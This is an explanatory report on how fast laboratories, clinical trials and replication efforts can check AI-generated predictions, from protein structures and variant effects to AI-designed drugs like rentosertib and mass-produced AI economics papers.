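If laboratories checked 10,000 materials a year, they would need 38 years to work through GNoME's list alone. Most of that list doesn't belong in the backlog, though, because nobody has a good reason to pay for checking it. Predictions with a proposed use are produced about twice as fast as laboratories can check them. If both rates held, the backlog would grow by 1,000 a year, and after three years a new prediction would wait about three years to be checked.

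Screening could remove this backlog. If the Florida team's three conditions worked equally well on other materials, only about 650 of the 2,000 predictions a year would go to the laboratory, which is well within its capacity. But most of the team's 34 compounds were combinations of metals, and the conditions may work less well for the oxides and sulfides that battery researchers often need.

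## How far are biological predictions ahead of laboratory tests?

Biology has far more untested predictions than materials science, but biologists can test some of them in large batches. They can sometimes put thousands of versions of a gene into one flask of cells and find out in a single experiment which ones work, whereas chemists usually have to make each new crystal separately. Other biological claims, such as that a drug slows ageing in mice, take years to test even in a laboratory with many robots.

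### 241 million predicted structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which AlphaFold predicts from the order of the amino acids. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* give the number of predictions in the public database as 241,070,489. To determine a structure by experiment, biologists purify the protein and then either grow crystals of it for X-ray measurements or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope. In 2025 they deposited 20,974 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. That was a record, but it is tiny next to the number of predictions:

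*241,070,489 predicted structures ÷ 20,974 experimental structures a year ≈ 11,500 years*

The true ratio is higher, because biologists often determine the same protein's structure again, for example with a different drug attached. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* show that the structures released in 2023 covered only 10,347 distinct proteins. At that rate, testing every protein in the database of predictions would take about 23,000 years.

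Growth makes a big difference over such long periods. Biologists deposited 14,573 structures in 2021, according to wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* (2025), so the yearly number has been growing by almost 10% a year. If this growth somehow continued, the total would pass 241 million in less than 80 years.

Nobody plans to test every predicted structure in the laboratory, since many of the proteins closely resemble one another and few people study most of the organisms they come from. The database can also shrink without any experiments. In its latest major update, EMBL-EBI removed 39 million predictions, about 160 times the number of structures the Protein Data Bank has collected since 1971, because the protein sequence catalogue that the database follows had retired those entries.

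### What can a confidence score replace?

Each AlphaFold prediction has a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how closely its local shape would match an experimental structure. In the AlphaFold database, an average of 70 or more counts as high confidence. For many single proteins, biologists now accept a high score in place of an experiment. CASP, a long-running contest to predict unpublished structures, has moved on to problems where deep learning is still inadequate, according to RCSB PDB.

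AlphaFold's confidence score covers only a protein's predicted shape. The AlphaFold Database's home page shows a malaria parasite protein with an average score of about 86, but describes it only as one that "may protect" the parasite from the immune system. A biologist would still have to test whether it does.

Scores are also less reliable for complexes, in which two or more proteins fit together. Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, predicted structures for about 31 million pairs of proteins, of which about 23 million were pairs of identical proteins. To choose a cutoff for the identical pairs, they tested a score on 1,968 proteins that experiments had shown in pairs and 2,211 that experiments had shown alone. Of the real pairs, 66% passed the cutoff, and 86% of the proteins that passed were real pairs, which implies that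 about 10% of the single proteins also passed.

That 86% depends on the test set, in which nearly half the protein pairs were real. If only a tenth of the 23 million predicted pairs were real, the same error rates would mean that more than half of those that passed were false. The actual share of false pairs is probably lower, because Han and colleagues added two more filters and only 7% of the predictions passed all three. Still, the 1.75 million pairs they released as high-confidence warrant more caution than high-scoring predictions for single proteins.

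They also found that the predicted complexes that passed, including about 57,000 pairs of different proteins, fell into 224,862 groups of similar structures. One experiment per group would take about 11 years at the 2025 pace. As with predicted crystals, testing a random sample of a few hundred would be enough to estimate the error rate.

### Thousands of variants in one flask

A missense variant is a change of one DNA letter that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Some cause serious disease, and many have no noticeable effect. Google DeepMind (2023) used a model called AlphaMissense to predict the effects of all 71 million possible missense variants in human genes. The model classed 57% as likely harmless, 32% as likely harmful and 11% as uncertain. Human experts had classified only about 0.1% of the 71 million.

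In September 2026 Google DeepMind published predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions*). That is about 127 times as many predictions, most of them for DNA that doesn't code for proteins.

Biologists can test variants in bulk with deep mutational scanning. They make a version of a gene for nearly every possible single change, put one version into each cell, and grow the cells in conditions where a cell does well only if the protein works. Variants that damage the protein become rarer, which biologists detect by sequencing the DNA before and after. The sequencing machine reads all the variants together, so adding another thousand costs much less than running another thousand experiments.

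One such experiment can measure hundreds or thousands of variants, according to Calhoun, Dawood and colleagues in *Combining multiplexed functional data to improve variant classification*. *MaveDB 2024* (2025) describes a public database with more than 7 million of these measurements from 1,884 datasets, or about 3,700 per dataset. If each experiment covered 3,700 variants, biologists could test all 71 million missense variants in about 19,000 experiments, or roughly one for each human gene, which would be a large but feasible project. Testing the 9 billion variants would take about 2.4 million experiments.

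The 7 million measurements cover at most about 3.5% of human genes, so they don't show that biologists have tested a tenth of the missense variants. The Atlas of Variant Effects Alliance's *Recent News* page says that its members' measurements cover a little over 700 genes, some of them from other organisms, and humans have about 20,000. Testing is also speeding up less than the database's rapid growth suggests, because about two-thirds of the datasets came from a drive to add previously published studies.

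Even a gene that laboratories have scanned may need another scan, because a scan for protein stability would miss variants that leave the protein stable but stop it from working. Calhoun and colleagues note that the same gene often has several scans, which sometimes measure different aspects of a variant's effect. Doctors also need evidence from patients before they rely on a result.

*AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that the scores of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, correlate with scanning results even when the models were not trained on mutation data. Biologists can therefore use these scores to decide which genes to scan first.

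### Proteins that bind

AI systems also design proteins that don't exist in nature. The usual first test is whether a design binds, or sticks, to a chosen target protein. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026), OpenAI reported evidence of binding across five targets. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structure of each target and marked where the new protein should attach. The model wrote code to design the proteins' shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

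The laboratory company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them bound. Of those 35, 18 bound to the target IL-17A and only one to the target TrkA (羅, *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, 2026). The overall rate of 10.9% is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Only three of the five targets were the same in both tests, so this isn't a fair comparison of the programs.

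Anthropic had run a larger test in August. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Claude models chose where the proteins should bind on each target, ran open-source design programs and ranked 30 designs per target, without human help on any design decision. Two outside firms made and measured the designs.

| Test | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
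|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, new small proteins | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| OpenAI, new sequences for proteins that bind MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| OpenAI, redesigned binding loops of nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Anthropic, new small proteins | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |

The second and third tests had high rates because they started with proteins that already bound their targets. Some new designs do nearly as well or better. For macrocyclic peptides, which are short ring-shaped chains, *Latent-X* (2025) reports rates above 90% on every target tested.

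Shanehsazzadeh notes that early projects tested between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any that bound to their targets. Recent projects often need to test only tens or hundreds. In Anthropic's test, Claude ranked the designs for each target, and 49% of its first choices bound.

A computer score still can't replace the binding test. None of Claude's 90 designs for one bacterial protein bound, but their scores were only slightly lower than those of designs for VEGF-A, where 54 out of 90 bound. The laboratory results weren't perfectly clear either, as the two firms' results agreed on 89% of the designs that both had measured.

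### Why binding is an early check

In a typical binding test, which takes place outside living cells, the laboratory fixes a design to a sensor, washes the target protein over it and measures how much sticks. A design that passes could still attach to the wrong part of the target, stick to many other proteins, or fall apart in the blood.

One of OpenAI's targets, PD-L1, is a protein that some cancer cells use to hide from the immune system. A protein that binds PD-L1 can treat cancer only if it stops the cells from hiding, for instance by covering the part of PD-L1 that immune cells touch. Five designs bound PD-L1, but 羅 notes that nobody has yet tested the new proteins' specificity, stability, biological activity or safety. OpenAI plans to test whether binding has effects such as killing cancer cells.

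In Anthropic's results, the binding sites of Claude's designs are also still predictions, because nobody determined the structure of any design attached to its target. Of 233 working designs tested against the mouse version of their target, 130 bound it. The other 103 did not, which would make them hard to test in ordinary mice.

Some projects test more than binding. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes a design program whose makers also tested proteins for function in living cells. When OpenAI described its work with Retro Biosciences in August 2025, it acknowledged that computer scores for protein models are often of limited value because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

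Producing a design costs far less than testing its biological effect in animals. Anthropic's computing budgets for all its design runs totalled $290,000, or about $200 for each design it sent for testing, excluding the cost of running Claude. If an animal test costs $50,000, which is a guess, testing all 354 successful designs would cost nearly $18 million. A sensible laboratory would test only the best two or three for each target, at a cost of about $2 million.

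### Hypotheses from AI co-scientists

AI systems also propose mechanisms, for example that a certain gene drives a disease. Google announced one of the best-known systems, the AI co-scientist, in February 2025, along with three follow-up tests. In one, some of the existing drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, worked against cancer cells in culture. In another, drugs aimed at targets it suggested for liver scarring reduced signs of scarring in small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue.

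The third test was about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The system proposed an explanation that researchers at Imperial College London had already confirmed but not yet published. Few AI proposals will have been confirmed in advance like this.

A few other systems have similar results. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* mentions Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that proposed a drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The drug had a promising effect on retinal cells in the laboratory. *AI for Biologists* describes Geneformer, a model that simulated deleting genes and suggested treatment targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Experiments later supported those targets.

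These tests show that AI can propose ideas worth testing, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the systems' other hypotheses were never followed up. Anthropic, by contrast, published results for every design it could measure, including the failures. The cell tests are also early checks, like the binding tests, since a drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may be too toxic for a patient.

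*Agentic AI Scientists* proposes a central registry where researchers would record every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it, which would make it possible to count the untested ones. There may be fewer distinct ideas than proposals, because in the paper's own test, 12 leading models from four providers tended to suggest similar hypotheses when given the same open-ended questions.

When they lack laboratory results, some researchers grade hypotheses against later papers. In *BioVerge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents biomedical literature from before 2024 and asked them to predict 177 relationships involving diabetes that appeared in papers published in 2024. This method is fast and cheap, but it tests whether an agent can guess what people will publish, so a correct idea that nobody had published would score badly.

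One agent hypothesized that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, by damaging blood vessels in the retina. The agent needed only a few database searches to propose this and then judge it plausible. To test it properly, researchers would have to expose diabetic animals to the metals for months, or measure the metals in people with diabetes and follow their eyesight for years.

### Tests that stay slow

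Robots can run some biology experiments very fast. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 controlled an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Scientific American reports that the system tested more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures in two months. At that pace, one laboratory could run more than 200,000 tests a year.

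The mixtures contained the machinery that cells use to make proteins, but no living cells. Each test was small, could be run on the same equipment as the others, and produced a single number, the amount of protein. Deep mutational scanning has similar advantages because each cell's DNA shows which variant the cell carries.

Researchers can't pool a test this way when they need to measure an effect on a whole animal. To find out whether a protein improves memory, they can usually give each group of mice only one treatment, and someone has to care for the mice and test them. A standard study of whether a chemical causes cancer exposes rats or mice to it for about two years. A laboratory with twice as many cages can run twice as many studies, but each study still costs about as much and takes just as long.

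Experiments on cells are in between. A biologist can test thousands of genetic changes together to see whether cells survive, but often needs a separate dish for each change to see how heart muscle beats or how nerve cells connect.

### The field estimate

This estimate excludes protein structures because biologists accept most high-confidence predictions without checking them. It also excludes simple binding tests because designers usually order them as soon as they choose their designs, so few designs are waiting to be tested.

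| | Variant effects that pooled tests can settle | Functions and mechanisms that need cell, animal or long-term studies |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate | about 100,000 a year, plus 1 million already waiting | perhaps 5,000 a year |
| Cost per check | $250 to $1,000 | $20,000 to $500,000 |
| Checking time | several months to a year for a whole gene | six months to three years |
| Checking capacity | about 32,000 a year | perhaps 2,000 a year |
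| Growth of output | perhaps 10% a year | perhaps 50% a year |
| Growth of capacity | perhaps 40% a year | perhaps 5% a year |

The first column counts only variants that somebody carries in a gene linked to disease, since doctors are most likely to need those results. According to Google DeepMind's 2023 figures, about 6% of possible missense variants, or 4.3 million, have already been seen in people. That is about 213 per gene, or about a million across the roughly 5,000 genes with a known link to an inherited disease. The number of new variants each year is a guess.

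This capacity estimate assumes that laboratories measure 1.5 million variants a year. Existing measurements average about 10,000 per gene, so this would cover 150 more genes a year, including about 32,000 variants that people are known to carry. If a scan costs $50,000 to $200,000 per gene, each variant known in people costs a few hundred dollars to measure. The other measurements are also useful, because they may include a variant that is later found in a patient for the first time.

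At today's capacity, a newly reported variant would not be tested for more than 30 years. But if testing capacity grew 40% a year and output stayed at 100,000 variants a year, capacity would overtake output in just over three years and clear the backlog in about nine. Most of this backlog began before AI, when cheap DNA sequencing revealed variants that nobody could interpret.

The figures in the second column are much less certain. They assume that 20,000 laboratories worldwide can run this kind of study, and that each year a quarter of them have an AI-generated idea worth testing and a tenth of them have the money and staff to test one. If output and capacity stayed the same, the backlog would grow by 3,000 a year, and after three years a new idea would wait four and a half years for its test to start. If only a tenth of the laboratories had an idea worth testing, there would be no backlog.

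## How long do AI-generated medical findings wait for clinical trials?

A new drug takes about ten years to go from first human testing to approval, but it spends only around 20 months of that time waiting for a trial to start. Most AI-designed drugs that have reached human testing are therefore unproven but not waiting for a trial to start. AI systems also suggest new uses for existing drugs, and those ideas wait much longer because few of them get funding for a trial.

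### The three phases

In phase 1, researchers give a drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to test whether it is safe and how the body handles it. In phase 2, they give it to patients to choose a dose and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the drug, a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing treatment, and compare the results. Phase 3 is the decisive check for a new drug, and the earlier phases screen out drugs that don't merit a phase 3 trial.

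*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated averages for each stage using trial contracts and regulators' records from 2000 to 2018.

| Stage | Patients per trial | Cost per trial | Length of stage | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 51 | $4 million | 28 months | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | $14 million | 34 months | 36% |
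| Phase 3 | 630 | $34 million | 38 months | 66% |
| Review by the US regulator, the FDA | none | $3 million | 16 months | 88% |

The trial costs are the average number of patients multiplied by the average cost per patient, in 2018 dollars. A drug usually needs about three phase 3 trials. At these rates, one in eight drugs that start phase 1 will be approved.

The stages overlap, so these averages imply a little over seven years from the first volunteer to approval. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts the total higher, at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Its author, Brian O'Dwyer, is an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers.

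### What takes ten years

Part of the wait depends on how fast the disease progresses. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually scars the lungs, and doctors track it by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports on the American patients in a phase 3 trial of nerandomilast. Those on placebo lost an average of 258 millilitres of capacity in a year, and those on the higher dose lost 126. Over 12 weeks at the same pace, the difference would have been only about 30 millilitres, which a trial could easily miss. More funding wouldn't make the lungs scar faster, so each patient has to stay in the trial for about a year.

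Patients, hospitals and money set a second limit. O'Dwyer reports that enrolling the patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The gaps companies leave between trials added up to about 17 months per drug in 2024, according to Drug Store News, and grew by three months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). O'Dwyer blames the gaps partly on late decisions by the companies, so they aren't all due to a shortage of hospitals.

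Trial capacity has hardly grown. Drug Store News reports 5,316 trial starts in 2019 and 5,318 in 2024. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, count 4,364 company-sponsored trials that finished in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024, though a US government shutdown may have delayed some records. Their figures by disease area imply that about 900 of these were phase 3. Companies stopped another 1,002 trials early, after those trials had drawn on the same pool of patients and staff.

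The regulator's review comes last. In Sertkaya and colleagues' data, it averages under 10 months for cancer drugs and nearly 32 months for pain drugs. A slow review delays patients' access to a drug, but it doesn't add to the backlog of unverified findings, because the trials have already produced their results.

Only the gaps between trials count as waiting, and they make up about a sixth of the ten years. Enrolment is a borderline case because the trial has already started, but more hospitals would shorten enrolment, as they would shorten a wait.

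### How many AI-discovered drugs are in trials?

Counts of AI-discovered drugs are unreliable, partly because companies differ on how much of the work AI has to do for a drug to qualify. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, cites a 2024 analysis that found 67 AI-discovered drugs among 6,147 in clinical development, about 1%. A widely repeated figure for early 2026 is 173, which Live in the Future traces to a blog. The blog also claimed that the number had doubled every 18 months since 2021 and that 15 to 20 of the drugs would enter phase 3 in 2026.

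That forecast was probably much too high, unless it included drugs that AI had helped with only slightly. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in what it calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown by phase for 2025 or 2026.

The success rates come from small samples too, but they agree fairly well. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered drugs. In phase 1, 80% to 90% succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In phase 2, about 40% did, which is typical. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a 75% success rate in phase 1 for AI-enabled drugs at small companies. In phase 2, these drugs did about as well as other drugs from similar companies, and there were too few phase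 3 results to analyse.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a likely explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a good molecule can fail there if the target's role in the disease has been misunderstood.

Better results in phase 1 also increase the demand for later trials. At historical success rates, about 22 of every 100 drugs that start phase 1 reach phase 3. If 85% succeeded in phase 1 and 40% of those succeeded in phase 2, 34 would reach phase 3.

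### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib is the AI-designed drug with the best-known trial results. Insilico used its software to identify the enzyme TNIK as a promising target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, then used generative AI to design a molecule to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, going from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, and Insilico then tested the candidate for safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

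The phase 2a trial (an early, small phase 2 trial) enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Eighteen took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day and 17 took a placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. Treatment lasted 12 weeks.

Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the drug's developers, reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference between the groups is about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% range of about −10 to 250 for this difference, which narrowly includes zero, so chance could explain it. The measurements were also noisy, with two patients' readings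 changing by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment.

Safety was the trial's main question, and the results were mixed. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of them while also taking the older IPF drug nintedanib. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed treatment, compared with 88% of those on placebo. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (PUMCH, 2025), a summary from the hospital that led the trial, mentions no serious safety issues, which seems too favorable.

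These results justify a larger trial but don't settle whether the drug works. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes that trial, in which 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main outcome is how fast their lung capacity declines.

The phase 2a trial took nine months to enrol its patients. At the same rate per site, the new trial will need about 19 months to enrol 320 people, and the last will finish treatment around April 2029. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* puts median survival at roughly two to four years after diagnosis, so many people diagnosed with IPF in 2026 will die before the result is known.

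Rentosertib also waited about two years between trials, from when the last phase 2a patient finished in August 2024 to when the first phase 3 patient received a dose. The phase 2a trial itself took only 14 months. Insilico used part of the gap to analyse and publish its results, and it had also planned a similar 60-patient trial in the United States, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Chinese hospitals were full, so preparation and planning probably caused more of the delay than a shortage of patients did.

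Other companies also need patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis for their trials. *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists three phase 3 trials of two other drugs, which together involve 2,450 patients with the disease. That is less than 0.1% of the 3 million or more people who have it, so any shortage is of specialist centres and of patients who live near them.

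### New uses for old drugs

Every Cure, a nonprofit organisation, uses AI to score millions of pairs of existing drugs and diseases by how likely the drug is to help. Each score costs almost nothing to produce. A repurposed drug can often skip phase 1 because doctors already know a lot about its safety, but somebody still has to show that it works against the new disease.

If one pair in 10,000 deserved a trial, each million pairs would lead to 100 trials. Those would cost about $1.4 billion at Sertkaya and colleagues' average for a phase 2 trial. Charities and universities may be able to run trials more cheaply than companies, though not always. *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* puts that trial's cost at €34 million. Companies have little reason to pay for trials of a drug whose patent has expired, because any manufacturer could sell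 it for the new use.

Searching health records is a cheaper way to screen drug candidates than running a clinical trial. If people who take a blood pressure drug rarely develop a particular disease, the drug becomes a better candidate for preventing it. But those people may also differ from others in age, income or general health. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends using existing data to narrow the list of hypotheses, because such data can show a correlation but can't establish a cause without further assumptions.

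### Testing an AI diagnostician

Diagnostic systems should be easier to test than drugs. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians.

Real patients may forget a symptom or refuse a test, unlike simulated patients, whose answers come from a written record. Sets of hard cases also tend to leave out people with little wrong, who are common in ordinary practice and can be harmed by a false alarm. A trial in real care would randomly assign patients to doctors with or without MAI-DxO and follow what happened to them. It would show whether doctors know when to overrule the system and whether more accurate diagnoses make patients healthier.

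Such a trial could be quick. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 10% of patients and MAI-DxO would cut this to 8%. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 6,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few large emergency departments could enrol that many within months, and most of the correct diagnoses would become clear soon afterwards. A bigger problem is that Microsoft might have replaced MAI-DxO by then, so doctors would have to decide whether the result still applied to the new version.

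### Ways to run more trials

In a platform trial, several drugs share one placebo group. Testing four drugs separately, with 160 patients in each group, takes 1,280 patients, but a shared placebo group reduces this to 800. In an adaptive trial, researchers can change the design at planned points, such as by dropping a failing dose. Both methods let researchers get more answers from the same hospitals, but neither shortens the wait for outcomes in a slow disease. Britain's RECOVERY trial used both in 2020 and showed within about three months that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives among patients in hospital with severe Covid-19. The result came quickly partly because the trial's main outcome was death within 28 days.

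AI can also search health records for patients who qualify for a trial. If this halved the enrolment time in the rentosertib trial, the last patient would finish about nine months earlier, but treatment would still take 52 weeks. When trials compete for the same patients, better matching may only move people from one trial to another. *Agentic Economies* adds that some people distrust researchers or live too far from a trial site, which software can't easily change. It also warns that AI may create more treatments for narrow groups of patients, and trials of those treatments would have fewer people to recruit from.

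A surrogate outcome is a quick measurement used in place of a slower one, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Of these methods, only this one shortens the time fixed by the disease. In the rentosertib trial, levels of a blood protein linked to scarring fell within 12 weeks, and fell further in patients whose lungs improved. A later trial might use that protein to get an earlier answer.

Another IPF drug, bexotegrast, shows that a surrogate can suggest a drug is working long before anyone knows whether it is safe to take for years. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that 12 weeks of treatment reduced signs of collagen in the lungs by 20% and slowed the loss of lung capacity. The drug's developer later stopped a larger trial after a safety review, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant discontinues late-stage lung disease trial for lead asset after safety review*.

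### The field estimate

This estimate leaves out diagnostic systems because their trials could be short and there are plenty of patients.

| | New AI-designed drugs that are ready for phase 3 | New uses for existing drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate | perhaps 5 a year | perhaps 200 a year, plus 1,000 already waiting |
| Cost per check | about $90 million | $5 million to $35 million |
| Checking time | about three years | one to three years |
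| Checking capacity | up to 140 a year, shared with all other new drugs | perhaps 50 a year |
| Growth of output | perhaps 60% a year | unclear |
| Growth of capacity | about zero | about zero |

In the first column, the output rate is a guess, and its growth assumes the blog's 18-month doubling time is right. The capacity is based on the 79 new drugs that companies launched worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute. At historical success rates, about 140 drugs have to enter phase 3 each year to produce that many launches.

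There is no general backlog of AI-designed drugs yet, though a single drug may still wait a year or two between trials. Output would overtake capacity in early 2029 if these drugs could take only a tenth of the 140 places, or in mid-2032 if they could take half. Companies would probably drop their weakest drugs, whether designed by AI or by people, so some of the backlog would never be tested.

The second column assumes that AI systems have scored 10 million pairs, that one in 10,000 merits a trial, and that funders spend $700 million a year on these trials at $14 million each. A new idea would wait about 20 years, and the wait would grow by three years every year. If only one pair in 100,000 merited a trial, 100 ideas would be waiting and 20 more would arrive each year, and the same budget would clear the queue in a little over three years.

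## Who checks AI-written social science?

A drug trial needs patients, but an AI system can complete a social science study using only data that governments already publish on millions of people. Confirming the result usually requires data the study didn't use, which somebody may have to pay to collect.

### From one line to 65 pages

In August 2026 the economist Jason Furman built a system called Paperwright, which he describes in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*. A user types in a topic, often a single line, and Anthropic's model Claude does the rest. Claude chooses a question, reads earlier research and gathers the data. It writes down its analysis plan before seeing any results, then runs the analysis, drafts the paper and puts it through simulated peer review. Before delivering the paper, it checks every number and quotation against its source.

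One of the first five papers is about whether data centres raise electricity prices. Claude used air pollution permits to date the first data centre in each of 182 US counties and compared those dates with local electricity prices. Over the next six years, household prices changed by about −0.4%, with a standard error of 0.7, so the paper reports no detectable effect. The 65-page paper comes with all its code. Furman warns that nobody has verified any of the five papers.

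If those 182 counties were unusual, rerunning the code wouldn't reveal it. A replicator could study counties whose first data centre opened after 2024, but would have to wait until the 2030s for six years of prices. Another country might already have the data, though its electricity market may work differently.

### 1,000 policy evaluations in four months

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich produces such papers in bulk. According to *HLER* (2026), a paper on a similar system that keeps people involved, APE finds a question, downloads public data, writes the statistical code and drafts the manuscript. It produced 1,000 papers between January and April 2026, on policies such as taxes, subsidies and laws. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), APE's developers, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, acknowledge that they didn't know how good the papers were because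 skilled reviewers would have cost too much.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a tournament in which a Google model compared papers in pairs, including 43 human papers from two leading economics journals. At first, the only result was a ranking. A ranking can show which papers a model prefers, but the top-ranked paper may still be wrong.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott later used an AI verifier to check all 1,000 papers. Every paper had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, according to *The Economist*, which Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Some of those errors invalidated the main result. *The Economist* also worked with the company Refine to check 100 papers that the top five economics journals accepted in 2026. One in ten had at least one grave error.

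The two audits used different methods, and the human papers had already passed peer review at very selective journals. But even if half of the 842 were false alarms, the share of APE papers with a severe error would be about four times the human share.

### A health survey with thousands of possible papers

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 5,000 people a year and publishes data on diet, blood chemistry and many diseases. An AI system can pick one measurement and one disease, fit a standard statistical model and write up the association, then do the same with the next pair.

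In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers of this type from the previous decade. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by October 9. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools contributed to the increase, along with paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts. However, their search identified papers by format, and a person with a template can write those too, so the count doesn't show how many AI produced.

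They also looked at 28 papers that each linked depression to a single factor. After they corrected for the number of associations tested, only 13 of the 28 links were still statistically significant. Without that correction, a system that tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables at the usual 5% threshold would find about 50 "significant" links.

NHANES examines new people in every round, so researchers can retest an association on later data for almost nothing. This would catch many chance results. It wouldn't help if, for example, people who take a certain vitamin are also richer and healthier, because the next round would probably have the same problem.

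### More submissions at *Organization Science*

Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT, according to *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares January 2022 to November 2023 with the same months two years later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the baseline includes a year in which authors could already use it.

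The abstracts were also run through Pangram, which estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so submissions with more AI writing account for all of the growth. Submissions of AI-assisted papers grew most at business schools that had responded strongly to an earlier ranking based on publication counts, which suggests that pressure to publish is part of the cause.

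Pangram can't detect who did the research. It may give a high score to a scholar who spends two years interviewing factory workers and then asks a chatbot to write the abstract, and it should give a low score to someone who leaves the entire analysis to AI but writes the paper by hand. The 42% therefore measures extra work for editors, and nobody knows how much of it consists of AI-generated findings.

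The editors rejected most of the heavily AI-written papers before peer review. Of 473 submissions whose abstracts scored above 70% for AI writing, they sent 144 to reviewers and asked for 15 (3.2%) to be revised and resubmitted. They did the same for 11.9% of submissions with little or no AI writing. The review process did not test the results on new data.

Economics journals may be under less pressure. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that 25% to 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, but submissions to economics and finance conferences and journals have risen less sharply. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that economists have gained new tools but not as many new questions or datasets.

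### How many replications can researchers run?

The best evidence on capacity comes from SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to assess research in the social and behavioural sciences. The plan was to replicate or reanalyse up to 300 papers and finish the first phase by June 2020 (Center for Open Science, *The SCORE Project*, 2019). The work was only winding down in May 2022 (Errington and Tyner, *Next Steps for the SCORE Project*, 2022).

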